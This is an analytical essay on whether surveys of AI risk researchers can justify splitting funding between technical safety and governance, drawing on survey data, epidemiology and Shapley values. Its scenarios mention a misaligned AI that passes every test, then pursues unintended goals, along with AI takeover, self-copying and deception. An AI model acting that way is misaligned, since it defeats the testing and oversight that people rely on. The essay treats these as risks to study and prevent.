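# Using surveys of AI risk researchers to divide effort between technical safety and governance

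## The surveys and the decision they are used for

Surveys of AI risk researchers usually ask people who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) how likely a catastrophe is, what would cause it, or what would help prevent it. Funders can use the answers to decide how to divide their grants between technical safety research and governance work, and researchers can use them to decide how much of their working lives to spend on each.

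Technical safety research is work on making capable AI systems behave as intended and on checking whether they do. Its core is alignment research, the study of how to give a system the goals its developers mean it to have. It also includes interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained system, and evaluations, which test what a system can and will do.

Governance work deals with the laws, agreements, company rules, institutions and public pressure that shape how people build and use AI. In an essay for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, Allan Dafoe described the field as concerned with how people make decisions about AI and which institutions would help them decide well. In practice, the field also includes technical work. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, ​included policy, law, international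 coordination and strategic analysis in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance. It also included "technical AI governance", meaning technical work that supports rules, such as ways to check that a developer is keeping to an agreement.

### The funder and the researcher

Funders often pay for technical safety and governance work from one budget. EA Funds, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, made technical AI safety and AI governance together a primary focus of its Transformative AI Fund. Coefficient Giving does much the same on a larger scale, with one fund that covers both technical safety research and governance work, according to ResearchConnect's listing for grant seekers, *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team made more than $150 million in grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving* page, which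 describes a fellowship with that team. Moving a tenth of that amount to governance would shift about $15 million in a year.

A researcher has less room to divide their effort, since most jobs are in one field or the other. The guide *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* reviews governance separately from technical safety research and information security. It adds that both of those fields may play a significant role in an effective governance agenda, and advises anyone serious about governance to become familiar with them. Someone trained in computer science may therefore be able to choose either technical safety or governance, and may look to the surveys for help in deciding.

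### Two ways to fail

The catastrophe in question is usually an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of what humanity's future could have been. Most of the 17 AI safety experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) understood the term in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some had in mind a takeover by AI systems, and others lasting damage to society with no single dramatic event.

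A technical failure is a catastrophe that occurs because nobody knew how to make the AI system safe. Suppose a company trains a very capable system, and it passes every test anyone can devise. Once in use, the system turns out to pursue a goal that nobody intended, and by then it is too capable to stop. The company was careful and under no pressure from rivals, but no existing method would have exposed the flaw.

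A coordination failure is a catastrophe that occurs because developers or states did not do what safety required, for instance under competitive pressure. Suppose a reliable test exists and takes six months to run. Two companies each expect the other to skip it and release first, so both skip it, and one releases a system that the test would have caught. Dafoe wrote in the Future of Humanity Institute essay that developers who believe they are in a winner-take-all race have strong reason to "cut corners". David Krueger, one of the experts McLean interviewed, saw the inability to solve global coordination problems as the underlying issue with AI. He compared it with climate change, where by his count 40 or 50 years of scientific consensus have not produced effective joint action.

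In the example of technical failure nobody had the necessary knowledge, while in the example of coordination failure somebody had it but the people who needed to act on it did not.

Risk attribution means assigning shares of a total risk to different causes. If a researcher puts the chance of existential catastrophe from AI at 20%, and thinks technical failure would cause three-quarters of such catastrophes and coordination failure the rest, they attribute 15 percentage points to technical failure and 5 to coordination failure.

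### Three kinds of survey

Many of the best-known surveys are about how large the risk is. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, Müller and Bostrom surveyed 550 people between 2012 and 2014. Respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields gave about a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and those in ordinary technical AI research gave about 7%. AI Impacts, a group that runs large surveys of machine learning researchers, reports that the median respondent in one of its surveys appeared to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5 to 10%. A funder can use such figures to decide whether to fund work on AI risk, but not to choose between alignment research and governance work, because a 10% risk could come almost entirely from technical problems or almost entirely from failures of coordination.

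Surveys of causes and scenarios come closer to that choice. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reported on an online survey from August 2020 that asked researchers to suppose AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that each of several scenarios was the one that had occurred. Other surveys name a cause, such as a shortage of technical safety research, and ask how much risk it creates. Both kinds of answer can be used for risk attribution, but using them as advice is a separate step. When a reader objected that the 2020 survey's results gave an interested party no idea what to do, one of its authors agreed. He wrote that the survey was meant only to find out what respondents thought had gone wrong if something did go wrong, and that somebody else could run a survey about interventions.

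In the remaining kind of survey, respondents say where more effort should go, as in a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders. Their answers depend on more than how they see the danger. Someone who says that governance needs more money may believe that coordination failure is the more likely catastrophe, or may believe only that good governance projects are short of money.

McLean asked the same people all three sorts of question in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. He asked how probable an existential catastrophe was, how it would most likely happen, and which research direction or other activity would do most to reduce the risk. The most common account of the catastrophe was a takeover by a misaligned AI system, whose goals differ from those its operators intended. Seven of the 17 people accepted that account to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The group was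 most excited about interpretability, evaluations that test a system from the outside, and governance research. The sample was small, and McLean warned against treating it as representative, but the interviews illustrate that a group can most often name misalignment as the cause and still include governance research among its favourite remedies.

### The proportional rule

Most people who want to base a decision on a survey of causes need a way to turn shares of risk into shares of effort. The simplest is the proportional rule, which divides effort in the same proportions as the attributed risk. If respondents attribute three quarters of the risk to technical causes, then under this rule three quarters of the effort should go to technical safety.

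In symbols, let *T* be the risk that respondents attribute to technical failure and *C* the risk that they attribute to coordination failure. The share of effort for technical safety research is then

*T* / (*T* + *C*)

and governance work receives the rest. With 15 points of technical risk and 5 points of coordination risk, the technical share is 15/20, or 75%. A funder who follows the rule puts $75 of every $100 into technical safety research and $25 into governance work. The size of the total risk drops out of the calculation: somebody who sees 3 points of technical risk and 1 point of coordination risk arrives at the same division, although this person is five times less worried.

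A single career is hard to divide in these proportions, so the researcher has to apply the rule to a group. Under the rule, three of every four people entering the field should go into technical safety research. For one person with no preference, this is a reason to choose technical work.

The proportional rule has some merits. If none of the risk were technical, technical safety research would do nothing to reduce it, and the rule would correctly give that research no money. The rule also keeps some effort on the smaller danger, which is sensible when nobody is sure of the shares. The general idea that effort should follow one's picture of the danger is reasonable too. Dafoe, in the Future of Humanity Institute essay, held that the best allocation of investments depends on beliefs about the nature of the problem. He thought it made more sense to concentrate on AI safety and on the groups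 at the cutting edge the more likely people think it is that a single AI system will rapidly outstrip everyone. The more they expect harm to come through markets, militaries and institutions, the more broadly he thought they should spread their attention. The proportional rule adds a specific ratio, which Dafoe did not give.

Maxime Riché took much of the same step in 2023, in the comments under the report by Clarke and colleagues. He started from the survey's probabilities and paired each scenario with a field of work that would make it less likely. He wrote that the results, taken at face value, implied that improving cooperation was only about half as impactful as working on the hard version of alignment. Riché specified that he meant only importance, which is one of three criteria in a common framework for comparing causes. The other two are neglectedness, which is how little effort a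 problem already receives, and tractability, which is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Someone who uses the proportional rule goes from Riché's comparison to a division of effort without considering either of these.

Clarke doubted that anyone could reasonably draw such implications from the survey and expected comparisons between specific plans to be much more useful. Riché agreed about specific plans but replied that high-level comparisons are "so much cheaper to do".

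The rule appeals largely because it is simple. It takes one division, and a funder can explain it to a board in a sentence. It also lets people defer to experts. Few grantmakers or people starting a career can judge for themselves whether a misaligned system or a reckless race is the greater danger, so it seems modest to leave the question to those who have spent years on it.

Apart from surveys, funders have few numbers to guide this decision. They would ideally know how much each grant lowers the risk, but nobody can measure that directly. EA Funds expects most of its early-stage grants to bring little or no return, with an occasional great success justifying the whole portfolio, so even a good record of past grants would be a poor guide to the next. The value of governance research is even harder to measure. Dafoe, writing for the Future of Humanity Institute, estimated that perhaps 80%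 of it comes from things other than the research product itself, such as expertise, credibility and a supply of trained people who are ready when a decision has to be made. Because these benefits are so diffuse, a median from a survey of experts looks solid by comparison.

Even people who reason openly from a split of risk may not divide their effort by it alone. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, explained his career choice in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He put the chance that humanity would go extinct after losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems at about 35%. He put a further 50% on a slower extinction, in which people gradually hand the economy over to machines. His split differs from the one between technical and coordination failure, but the same arithmetic applies. If he divided his time in proportion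 to risk, loss of control would get 35/85 of it, or about two days in a five-day week. Critch reported giving it one to one and a half days, and he was building a healthcare company as his main answer to the slower danger. One of his reasons was that loss of control had become much less neglected than when he began.

Anyone who applies the proportional rule to a survey takes four things for granted:

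1. The survey question measured the split, so that respondents really were dividing the risk between technical failure and coordination failure.
2. The two causes are separable, so that each possible catastrophe belongs to one of them and each kind of work reduces only its own.
3. Existing effort does not matter, so that the money and people already committed to each side have no bearing on where the next dollar or year should go.
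4. Effort works equally well on both sides, so that the same increase in effort would remove the same fraction of either risk.

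## Read what the surveys asked and who answered

Readers can start with the questionnaires to find out whether respondents divided the risk between technical failure and coordination failure. Two surveys, from 2020 and 2021, matter most here because they went to people who study AI risk for a living and because readers have used them as evidence about the causes of that risk. Both predate ChatGPT, so their numbers are a poor guide to what researchers believe now.

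### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI. Most were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, and some had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four people (about 38%) replied.

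In both questions he asked how likely it is that the future will be "drastically less" valuable than it might have been. In one, called the shortfall question here, the reason was "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research". In the other, the misalignment question, it was that AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

In a note on the shortfall question, Bensinger explained that respondents should compare our future with that of a world much like ours, except that it made a huge effort in technical safety research. For example, he suggested that copies of human minds running on computers might let ten thousand top researchers work together for 200 subjective years, or two million researcher-years, well before anyone built AGI. A respondent who answered 20% therefore saw a one-in-five chance that our future would be drastically worse than that world's.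 We can't infer from this answer what a few more grants would achieve, because no funder can buy anything close to the effort Bensinger described.

The misalignment question, which involves no such comparison, covers any drastic loss that comes from AI systems not doing what their deployers intended, whatever the reason. It includes losses caused by a careful company that had no way of finding the flaw in its system, and by a company that skipped a six-month test to beat a rival.

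The mean answers were about 0.3 for the shortfall question and 0.4 for the misalignment question. The medians were 0.2 and 0.3.

Bensinger did not ask how likely a catastrophe was as a result of too little governance. He had at first planned to ask only the shortfall question. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, proposed something like the misalignment question, and Bensinger asked both in case the answers turned out very different. Any "coordination share" from this survey is therefore a remainder that readers work out for themselves. They take the misalignment answer as the total risk and the shortfall answer as its technical part, and call the difference coordination:

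remainder = misalignment answer − shortfall answer

With the mean answers, this gives 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, a quarter of the total. Under the proportional rule, technical safety research would get $75 of every $100 and governance work $25.

The subtraction has some merit, but it counts one kind of technical failure as a coordination problem. Bensinger expected a lower answer to the shortfall question from people who thought misaligned AI would remain a serious danger even after a major research effort. For someone who reasoned that way, the difference is the misalignment risk that research cannot remove. Part of that risk would come from developers who ignore the research, but another part would come from the possibility, raised by one respondent, that nobody can solve alignment at all. That would be a technical failure by definition, because nobody would know how to make the system safe.

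### The remainder, respondent by respondent

Bensinger published the answers in a spreadsheet, so anyone can do the subtraction for each respondent. The figures below are calculated from that spreadsheet. They cover 43 people and exclude one who gave ranges instead of single numbers.

Of these 43, 29 gave a higher probability for misalignment than for a research shortfall, nine gave the same probability for both, and five gave a higher one for the shortfall. For those five the remainder is negative, which is impossible for a share of a risk. One of them answered 10% to the shortfall question and 5% to the misalignment question, so this person's "coordination risk" would be minus 5%. Another explained that some AI dangers other than misalignment also have technical solutions. This person counted such dangers only under the shortfall question, so the shortfall answer was not part of the misalignment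 answer and subtracting it makes no sense.

The remainder is zero for the nine people who gave equal answers. Some of them probably did not distinguish sharply between the questions, since a literal zero would mean that people who work on AI risk saw no danger from coordination failure. One wrote that they were "not thinking too hard about the difference".

The mean remainder of 10 percentage points also depends heavily on a few respondents. The median is 5 points, and the five largest remainders make up half of the total.

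Bensinger asked people to tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis. The table compares those who ticked only one. It shows the remainder as a share of the misalignment answer, which is how a reader would convert it into a coordination share.

| Respondents | Number | Shortfall, mean | Misalignment, mean | Remainder share, from means | Shortfall, median | Misalignment, median | Remainder share, from medians |
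|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All single-number answers | 43 | 30% | 40% | 25% | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Technical only | 26 | 34% | 42% | 20% | 22.5% | 35% | 36% |
| Strategy only | 10 | 19% | 32% | 41% | 12% | 16.5% | 27% |

Suppose one funder relies on the technical researchers' mean answers and another on the strategy researchers'. The second would give governance about twice as large a share as the first. If both used medians instead, the first would give governance the larger share.

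The strategy group had only ten members, so one person could move its means a long way. One member answered 80% and 95%, and without that person the group's means fall from 19% and 32% to about 12% and 25%. The technical group's means were higher partly because four of its 26 members worked at MIRI, whose staff gave very high probabilities. Without those four, the means are about 28% and 36%.

Respondents' comments show that they read the questions in different ways. One person from OpenAI answered 15% to the shortfall question and 30% to the misalignment question, assuming that the researchers would finish their work and hand a blueprint to whoever was building AGI. If the question had meant that the same researchers would build the system themselves, this person would have given about the same answer to both, leaving almost no remainder. Someone at the Future of Humanity Institute answered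 10% and 50%, but thought 15% might be a better answer to the misalignment question if it was meant narrowly. A colleague there answered 48% and 56%, but would have lowered the 56% to 38% on a literal reading. If these three had answered on their alternative readings and the other answers had stayed the same, the mean remainder for all 43 respondents would have been 8.4 points instead of 10.

Other respondents disagreed about what counts as technical research. One from the Center for Human-Compatible AI counted failures to apply safety research under the shortfall question. One from Open Philanthropy excluded deployment-related work from technical research, and gave this as the reason for a 30-point gap between the two answers. The first respondent may therefore have included in the shortfall answer the same failures that the second left out. The first also said that a few more hours of thought,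 or a change of mood, could easily shift the answers by tens of percentage points.

### Scenarios in place of causes

Maxime Riché's comparison between cooperation and alignment came from the August 2020 survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who published a summary in June 2021. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at a dozen organisations that work on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied, or 56%. On the assumption that a catastrophe had occurred, respondents gave a probability for each of five scenarios:

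- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Many AI systems, accidentally trained to seek influence, cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence over the future.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
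- One or more people or groups misuse AI on purpose, outside such a war.

A sixth option, "other scenarios", covered everything else. The median probability was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for the sixth option.

The three scenarios with misaligned AI can't simply be counted as technical failure, or war and misuse as coordination failure, because each scenario describes what happens in the catastrophe and leaves open why nobody prevented it. The median respondent put 50% on the three misalignment scenarios taken together, but a hostile system could come from a developer who had no method for making it safe, or from one who had a method and did not use it. "Other scenarios" has the highest median of the six options, and a reader can't assign it to either side because most of the scenarios that respondents described there had no public write-up.

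Respondents also disagreed more than the medians suggest. Although the medians are nearly equal, few respondents thought the scenarios about equally likely. 89% gave a probability of 10% or less to at least two of them, and 64% did so for at least three. Each scenario had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. For the scenario in which a single system takes over, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. A funder who used 5% would give this scenario a quarter of the weight that a funder who used 20% would, though neither figure is an outlier.

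Respondents had little confidence in their own numbers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (the kind of certainty people have about a fair die). Since their first year in the field, 69% had lowered their probability for the single-system takeover. According to the paper, these people may simply have come to expect some other scenario to happen first.

Astral Codex Ten, which had the full results before publication, noted that people were slightly more concerned about the dangers of their own field. Those in government and policy worried more about war and misuse, and those in technology about failures to solve hard optimisation problems. The difference was on the order of 10% versus 15% for a scenario. That is small in absolute terms, but a survey with more policy researchers would still yield a larger share for the human causes, even if nobody had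 changed their mind.

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett did not ask about interventions, and they made only modest claims about their numbers. They wrote that they would do many things differently in another survey, and one of them named overlap between the scenarios as a particular weakness. They mainly concluded that researchers disagreed and were unsure, so somebody should study the scenarios in more detail.

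### Why one survey found 10% and the other 30%

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also asked for the overall probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10% and the mean 23%. Less than a year later, Bensinger's question about misalignment had a median answer of 30% and a mean of 40%, although both surveys went to people at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI.

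The definitions make the gap harder to explain, because on their own they should have given the 2020 survey the higher number. In that survey, a catastrophe counted as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes wars and deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's misalignment question leaves out.

Bensinger and a co-author of the 2020 survey publicly discussed possible reasons, including the mix of employers. Among respondents who named an employer, five of 27 in Bensinger's survey worked at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the 2020 survey. The five from MIRI averaged 80% on the misalignment question, while the six from OpenAI averaged about 21%.

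The mix of employers accounts for a fair part of the difference in means but little of the difference in medians. Removing the five MIRI answers from Bensinger's data lowers the mean from 40% to 35% but leaves the median at 30%. Some of the people who gave no employer may also have worked at MIRI. Removing everyone who gave no employer as well leaves 22 people, with a mean of about 28% and a median of 26%.

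The answer scale may have mattered too. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of probabilities, with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger let people write any number. He suggested that offering so many low options makes low answers look normal. The low options also came first, though he doubted that the order had much effect.

Wording may also have affected the answers. The 2020 survey's author thought that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been sounds more likely than an existential catastrophe, even if the two phrases mean roughly the same thing. Some respondents in 2020 may have read "existential catastrophe" as extinction, despite the definition. Bensinger would count the loss of a tenth of the future's potential value as an existential catastrophe, whereas Toby Ord's definition requires the loss of most of that potential. One of Bensinger's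 respondents found the phrase so unclear that they gave an answer halfway between two readings.

Finally, Bensinger's respondents may have known his views. He sent out the questions after a public discussion in which he criticised an analysis for giving a low probability to one class of AI risk scenarios. He acknowledged that the discussion might have influenced the answers of people who had followed it, or that they might have been reluctant to disappoint him.

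Nobody has measured how much each of these things contributed. Together with chance, they may have produced the 20-point difference between the medians of two surveys with overlapping groups of respondents. That difference is twice the mean remainder of 10 points from which readers calculate a coordination share.

### Other populations, other questions

Both surveys went to people who had already chosen to work on AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed a wider group. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. That makes at most about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported Field's research.

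Field asked people to rate nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. Yet 77% of all respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Many academics and people in industry evidently took these risks seriously but also thought that others exaggerated them.

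A third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem, so they could hardly have judged how much danger comes from failing to solve it. This is a reason to ask specialists about causes, but people who think the danger is small seldom become specialists. Field saw a similar problem in his own sample, since people interested in AI safety may have been more willing to answer. None of his nine statements was about governance or competition between developers, so his results don't separate technical failure from coordination failure.

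Field also tested whether reading a text changes experts' opinions, which bears on whether Bensinger's views could have influenced his respondents. Field gave each participant one of four texts at random, including a vivid warning about the near future and a news article that did not mention extinction, and asked about the same statements before and after. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. This suggests that a single text does little to change experts' opinions, but it leaves open whether people adjust a probability, which they may be making up on the spot, to suit the person asking.

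By contrast, the largest of these surveys, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reported that only 3% of AI researchers were most worried about existential risk. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses. The 3% comes from an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which 3,718 people answered. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk had 3.4%.

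O'Donovan and colleagues presented this as a corrective to the attention that AI safety researchers give to long-term and speculative dangers. It is good evidence that extinction is not the main worry of most people who publish on AI. It is weak evidence of how likely they think extinction is, because the question allowed only one main worry. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction and is certain that misinformation is already doing harm may well write "misinformation". Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. Alignment and control was a separate category, with 4.0%.

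Comparing this result with the work of AI Impacts shows the effect of the question. AI Impacts asks machine learning researchers directly for the probability of very bad outcomes, and Field reports that roughly 40% of respondents to its survey put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. The populations overlap, since both surveys drew on people who had published machine learning papers. O'Donovan and colleagues objected to the AI Impacts question because it treats researchers as forecasters and leaves no room for other ways of framing the risk. The open question is better for learning what researchers are thinking about, but it doesn't give funders a probability.

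A survey's wording can also affect who answers it. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that he declined after reading the questions. Many of them, he said, came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task. If other sceptics also declined, the respondents were more worried than the field as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues, whose survey had a response rate of 7.6%, also expected some self-selection in their sample.

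How their free-text answers split between technical and coordination worries can also depend heavily on who sorts them. A reader might count "alignment and control" and "black box", the worry that nobody understands how models reach their results, as technical, for a total of 7.8% of answers. Counting profit-driven development, irresponsibility, speed and geopolitics as coordination gives that side a similar share, 8.0%. Adding worries about regulation, concentrated power and technology companies raises it to 18.0%. These totals are sums of the published categories and may count some people twice, because an answer could fall into as many as three categories. Both ways of sorting are defensible, but they lead to very different budgets under the proportional rule.

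### The search for a direct question

No survey published in 2025 or 2026 appears to ask researchers to divide existential risk from AI between technical failure and coordination failure, though some recent surveys cover related questions. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, most of them thought the major risks came from how people might use the technology and from its effects on society. Those risks include criminals using chatbots as well as companies racing to develop AI, so a funder cannot treat the result as a judgment that coordination failure is the greater risk.

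Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to asking about the split between technical safety and governance. Late in 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their ratings. Two of the risks roughly correspond to the two sides of the split. "Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems able to cause mass harm, for example through deception or by spreading copies of themselves. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between developers or states that make the release of unsafe systems more likely. If nobody took new measures, the experts on average estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities and a 16.6% chance from competitive dynamics.

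The proportional rule has a precedent. According to Saeri and colleagues, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Applying the rule to this pair would give technical safety research 21.5 / (21.5 + 16.6), or about 56% of the effort, and governance work 44%.

But the two categories overlap, so their ratings can't be read as shares of one total. Harm from dangerous capabilities may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or other failures, so that category is wider than technical failure. Competitive dynamics causes harm largely through the early release of unsafe systems, which may well have dangerous capabilities. An expert could therefore have had the same catastrophe in mind for both ratings. Across the full list, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of at least 10% and the other six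 more than 5%, which adds up to more than 210%. Probabilities can add up to more than 100% when the events overlap or can happen together, but shares of a single risk must add up to exactly 100%.

The threshold was also much lower than existential catastrophe, since a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses counted as catastrophic. The order of the two risks is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. Both had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5.

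Press coverage can distort the picture further. In *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), the University of Queensland's press summary, Michael Noetel, one of the study's lead researchers, named AI cyberattacks, weapons development, competitive pressures and governance failure as the experts' top priorities. In the severity ranking, however, dangerous capabilities, which he did not name, comes first, and governance failure is not in the top five. He may have meant a different rating, since the experts also scored their overall concern about each risk. A grantmaker who saw only the press summary could conclude that the experts had put governance problems ahead of technical ones.

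## Test whether the two causes can be separated

Even if a survey directly asked researchers to divide the risk, their answers would support the proportional rule only if the two causes can be separated.

The examples used earlier to define the two failures don't clearly separate the causes, because work on the other cause could also have prevented each catastrophe. The careful company that missed a flaw no existing method could detect illustrated technical failure, but an agreement to build nothing so capable until such a method existed would have prevented the catastrophe. Coordination failure was illustrated by two companies that skipped a six-month safety test, and researchers would probably have prevented that catastrophe if they had shortened the test to an afternoon.

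### Shares that add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists face the same difficulty whenever several causes act together to produce a disease. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a case of disease as something that came before it and without which the case would not have occurred, or would have occurred later. Most causes in this sense are only components of a complete mechanism, or "sufficient cause", which is a minimal set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable.

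They compare this with turning on a light. People think of the switch as the cause because it is usually the last thing to move, but the light also needs power, good wiring and a working bulb. In a takeover by a misaligned AI system, the system's behaviour is the switch. Researchers who name misalignment as the cause may be right but still leave out the race that led people to deploy the system. In the Future of Humanity Institute essay, Dafoe warned against neglecting earlier causes, giving the example that policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investments in chemotherapy.

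Rothman and Greenland illustrate the arithmetic with invented rates of head and neck cancer. People who neither smoke nor drink alcohol have 1 case per 100,000 person-years (one person-year is one person followed for a year). The rate is 3 for people who only drink, 4 for people who only smoke and 12 for people who do both. Without smoking, the last group's rate would have been 3, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. Without alcohol, it would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8 of every 12, or 67%. Epidemiologists call these shares attributable fractions, and here they add up to 142%.

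The sum exceeds 100% because some cases count twice. On the simplest reading of the rates, 1 of the 12 cases would happen anyway, 3 need smoking but not alcohol, 2 need alcohol but not smoking, and 6 need both. Avoiding either smoking or alcohol would have prevented those six, so each counts once toward smoking and once toward alcohol. When a disease has many interacting causes, a single case can count many times, and the sum has no upper limit.

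So nobody can find one cause's share by subtracting the shares of the others. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was attributable to exposures at work. Some critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious because it treats every case as having a single cause. The 40% estimate may still have been too high, but the critics could not show that by subtraction.

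Readers make the same mistake if they subtract Bensinger's shortfall answer from his misalignment answer and call the remaining 10 points the coordination share. At best, those 10 points are the risk that would be left after an enormous research effort. Better coordination might remove them and also many of the 30 points that the readers counted as technical.

A similar misreading occurs in breast cancer research. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, some reports attribute about 25% of cases to the major known risk factors, and people have used this to imply that the other 75% have no known cause. But a known cause may also have contributed to some of those other cases, if something else would have produced the disease without it.

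People may also disagree about shares because they take different things for granted. Rothman and Greenland use the example of yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet. Both have observed correctly, and there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. Similarly, a researcher who takes competition between AI companies for granted will tend to see the missing safety method as the cause of a catastrophe, while one who expects research to continue much as it does now will tend to see the competition as the cause.

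Even when causes do not interact, their shares can appear not to add up if each is calculated against a different baseline. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example in which 20% of a population has an exposure that doubles the risk of cancer, another 30% has one that triples it, and nobody has both. A standard formula, applied to one exposure at a time, gives shares of about 17% and 37.5%, or 54% in total, but together the exposures account for only about 44%. The totals differ because each calculation assumes that everyone without that exposure has the ordinary risk, including the people who have the other one. Measured against the same total, the shares are about 11% and 33%, which add up to 44%.

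One respondent to Bensinger's survey noticed a similar problem. The shortfall question specified a comparison with a world that had a huge research effort, but the respondent asked which worlds the misalignment question was meant to compare. Anyone who subtracts one answer from the other has to assume that both used the same baseline.

### Two cases with the same even split

Solving one problem may make the other much less important to solve, or it may achieve little until the other is solved too. The two invented cases below illustrate these possibilities. In both, the risk of existential catastrophe is 40% if neither problem is solved and 5% if both are.

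| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with neither problem solved | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with only the technical problem solved | 10% | 38% |
| Risk with only the coordination problem solved | 10% | 38% |
| Risk with both solved | 5% | 5% |
| Points removed by the first solution | 30 | 2 |
| Points removed by the second solution | 5 | 33 |
| Shapley value of each cause | 17.5 points | 17.5 points |

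In Case A, solving either problem alone removes 30 of the 40 points of risk, so technical failure and coordination failure each account for 75% of it. Perhaps a good safety method would be so cheap that even racing companies would use it, and companies that stopped racing would have time to find one.

In Case B, greatly reducing the risk takes both a method that works and companies patient enough to find and use it. Having only one of these removes 2 of the 40 points, so each cause seems to account for 5% of the risk. Having both removes 35 points, or 87.5%. Someone who looked only at the separate shares would wrongly conclude that neither cause mattered much.

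A survey about causes could give a very different impression of Case B. In at least 31 of the 40 points, either problem would have been enough to cause the catastrophe. A researcher could truthfully name technical failure as a cause of those catastrophes, even though solving the technical problem alone would not have prevented them. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* cites the epidemiologists Greenland and Robins, who distinguish excess cases, which would not have occurred without the exposure, from etiologic cases, in which the exposure played a part even if another cause would have produced the disease later. A funder wants to know about excess cases, but a respondent who is asked what went wrong may well answer about etiologic ones.

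Shapley values offer a way to get shares that do add up. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, devised them in 1953 to divide the gains of a group among its members. Applied to two causes, the method works as follows:

1. Suppose that people solve the technical problem first, and note how many points of risk this removes.
2. Suppose instead that they solve it second, after the coordination problem, and note how many points it removes then.
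3. Take the average of the two numbers. This is the technical share.
4. Do the same for the coordination problem.

In Case A, the technical problem is worth 30 points if people solve it first and 5 if they solve it second, which averages 17.5. In Case B, it is worth 2 points if they solve it first and 33 if they solve it second, which also averages 17.5. The coordination problem gets the same value in each case, so the split is 50/50 both times.

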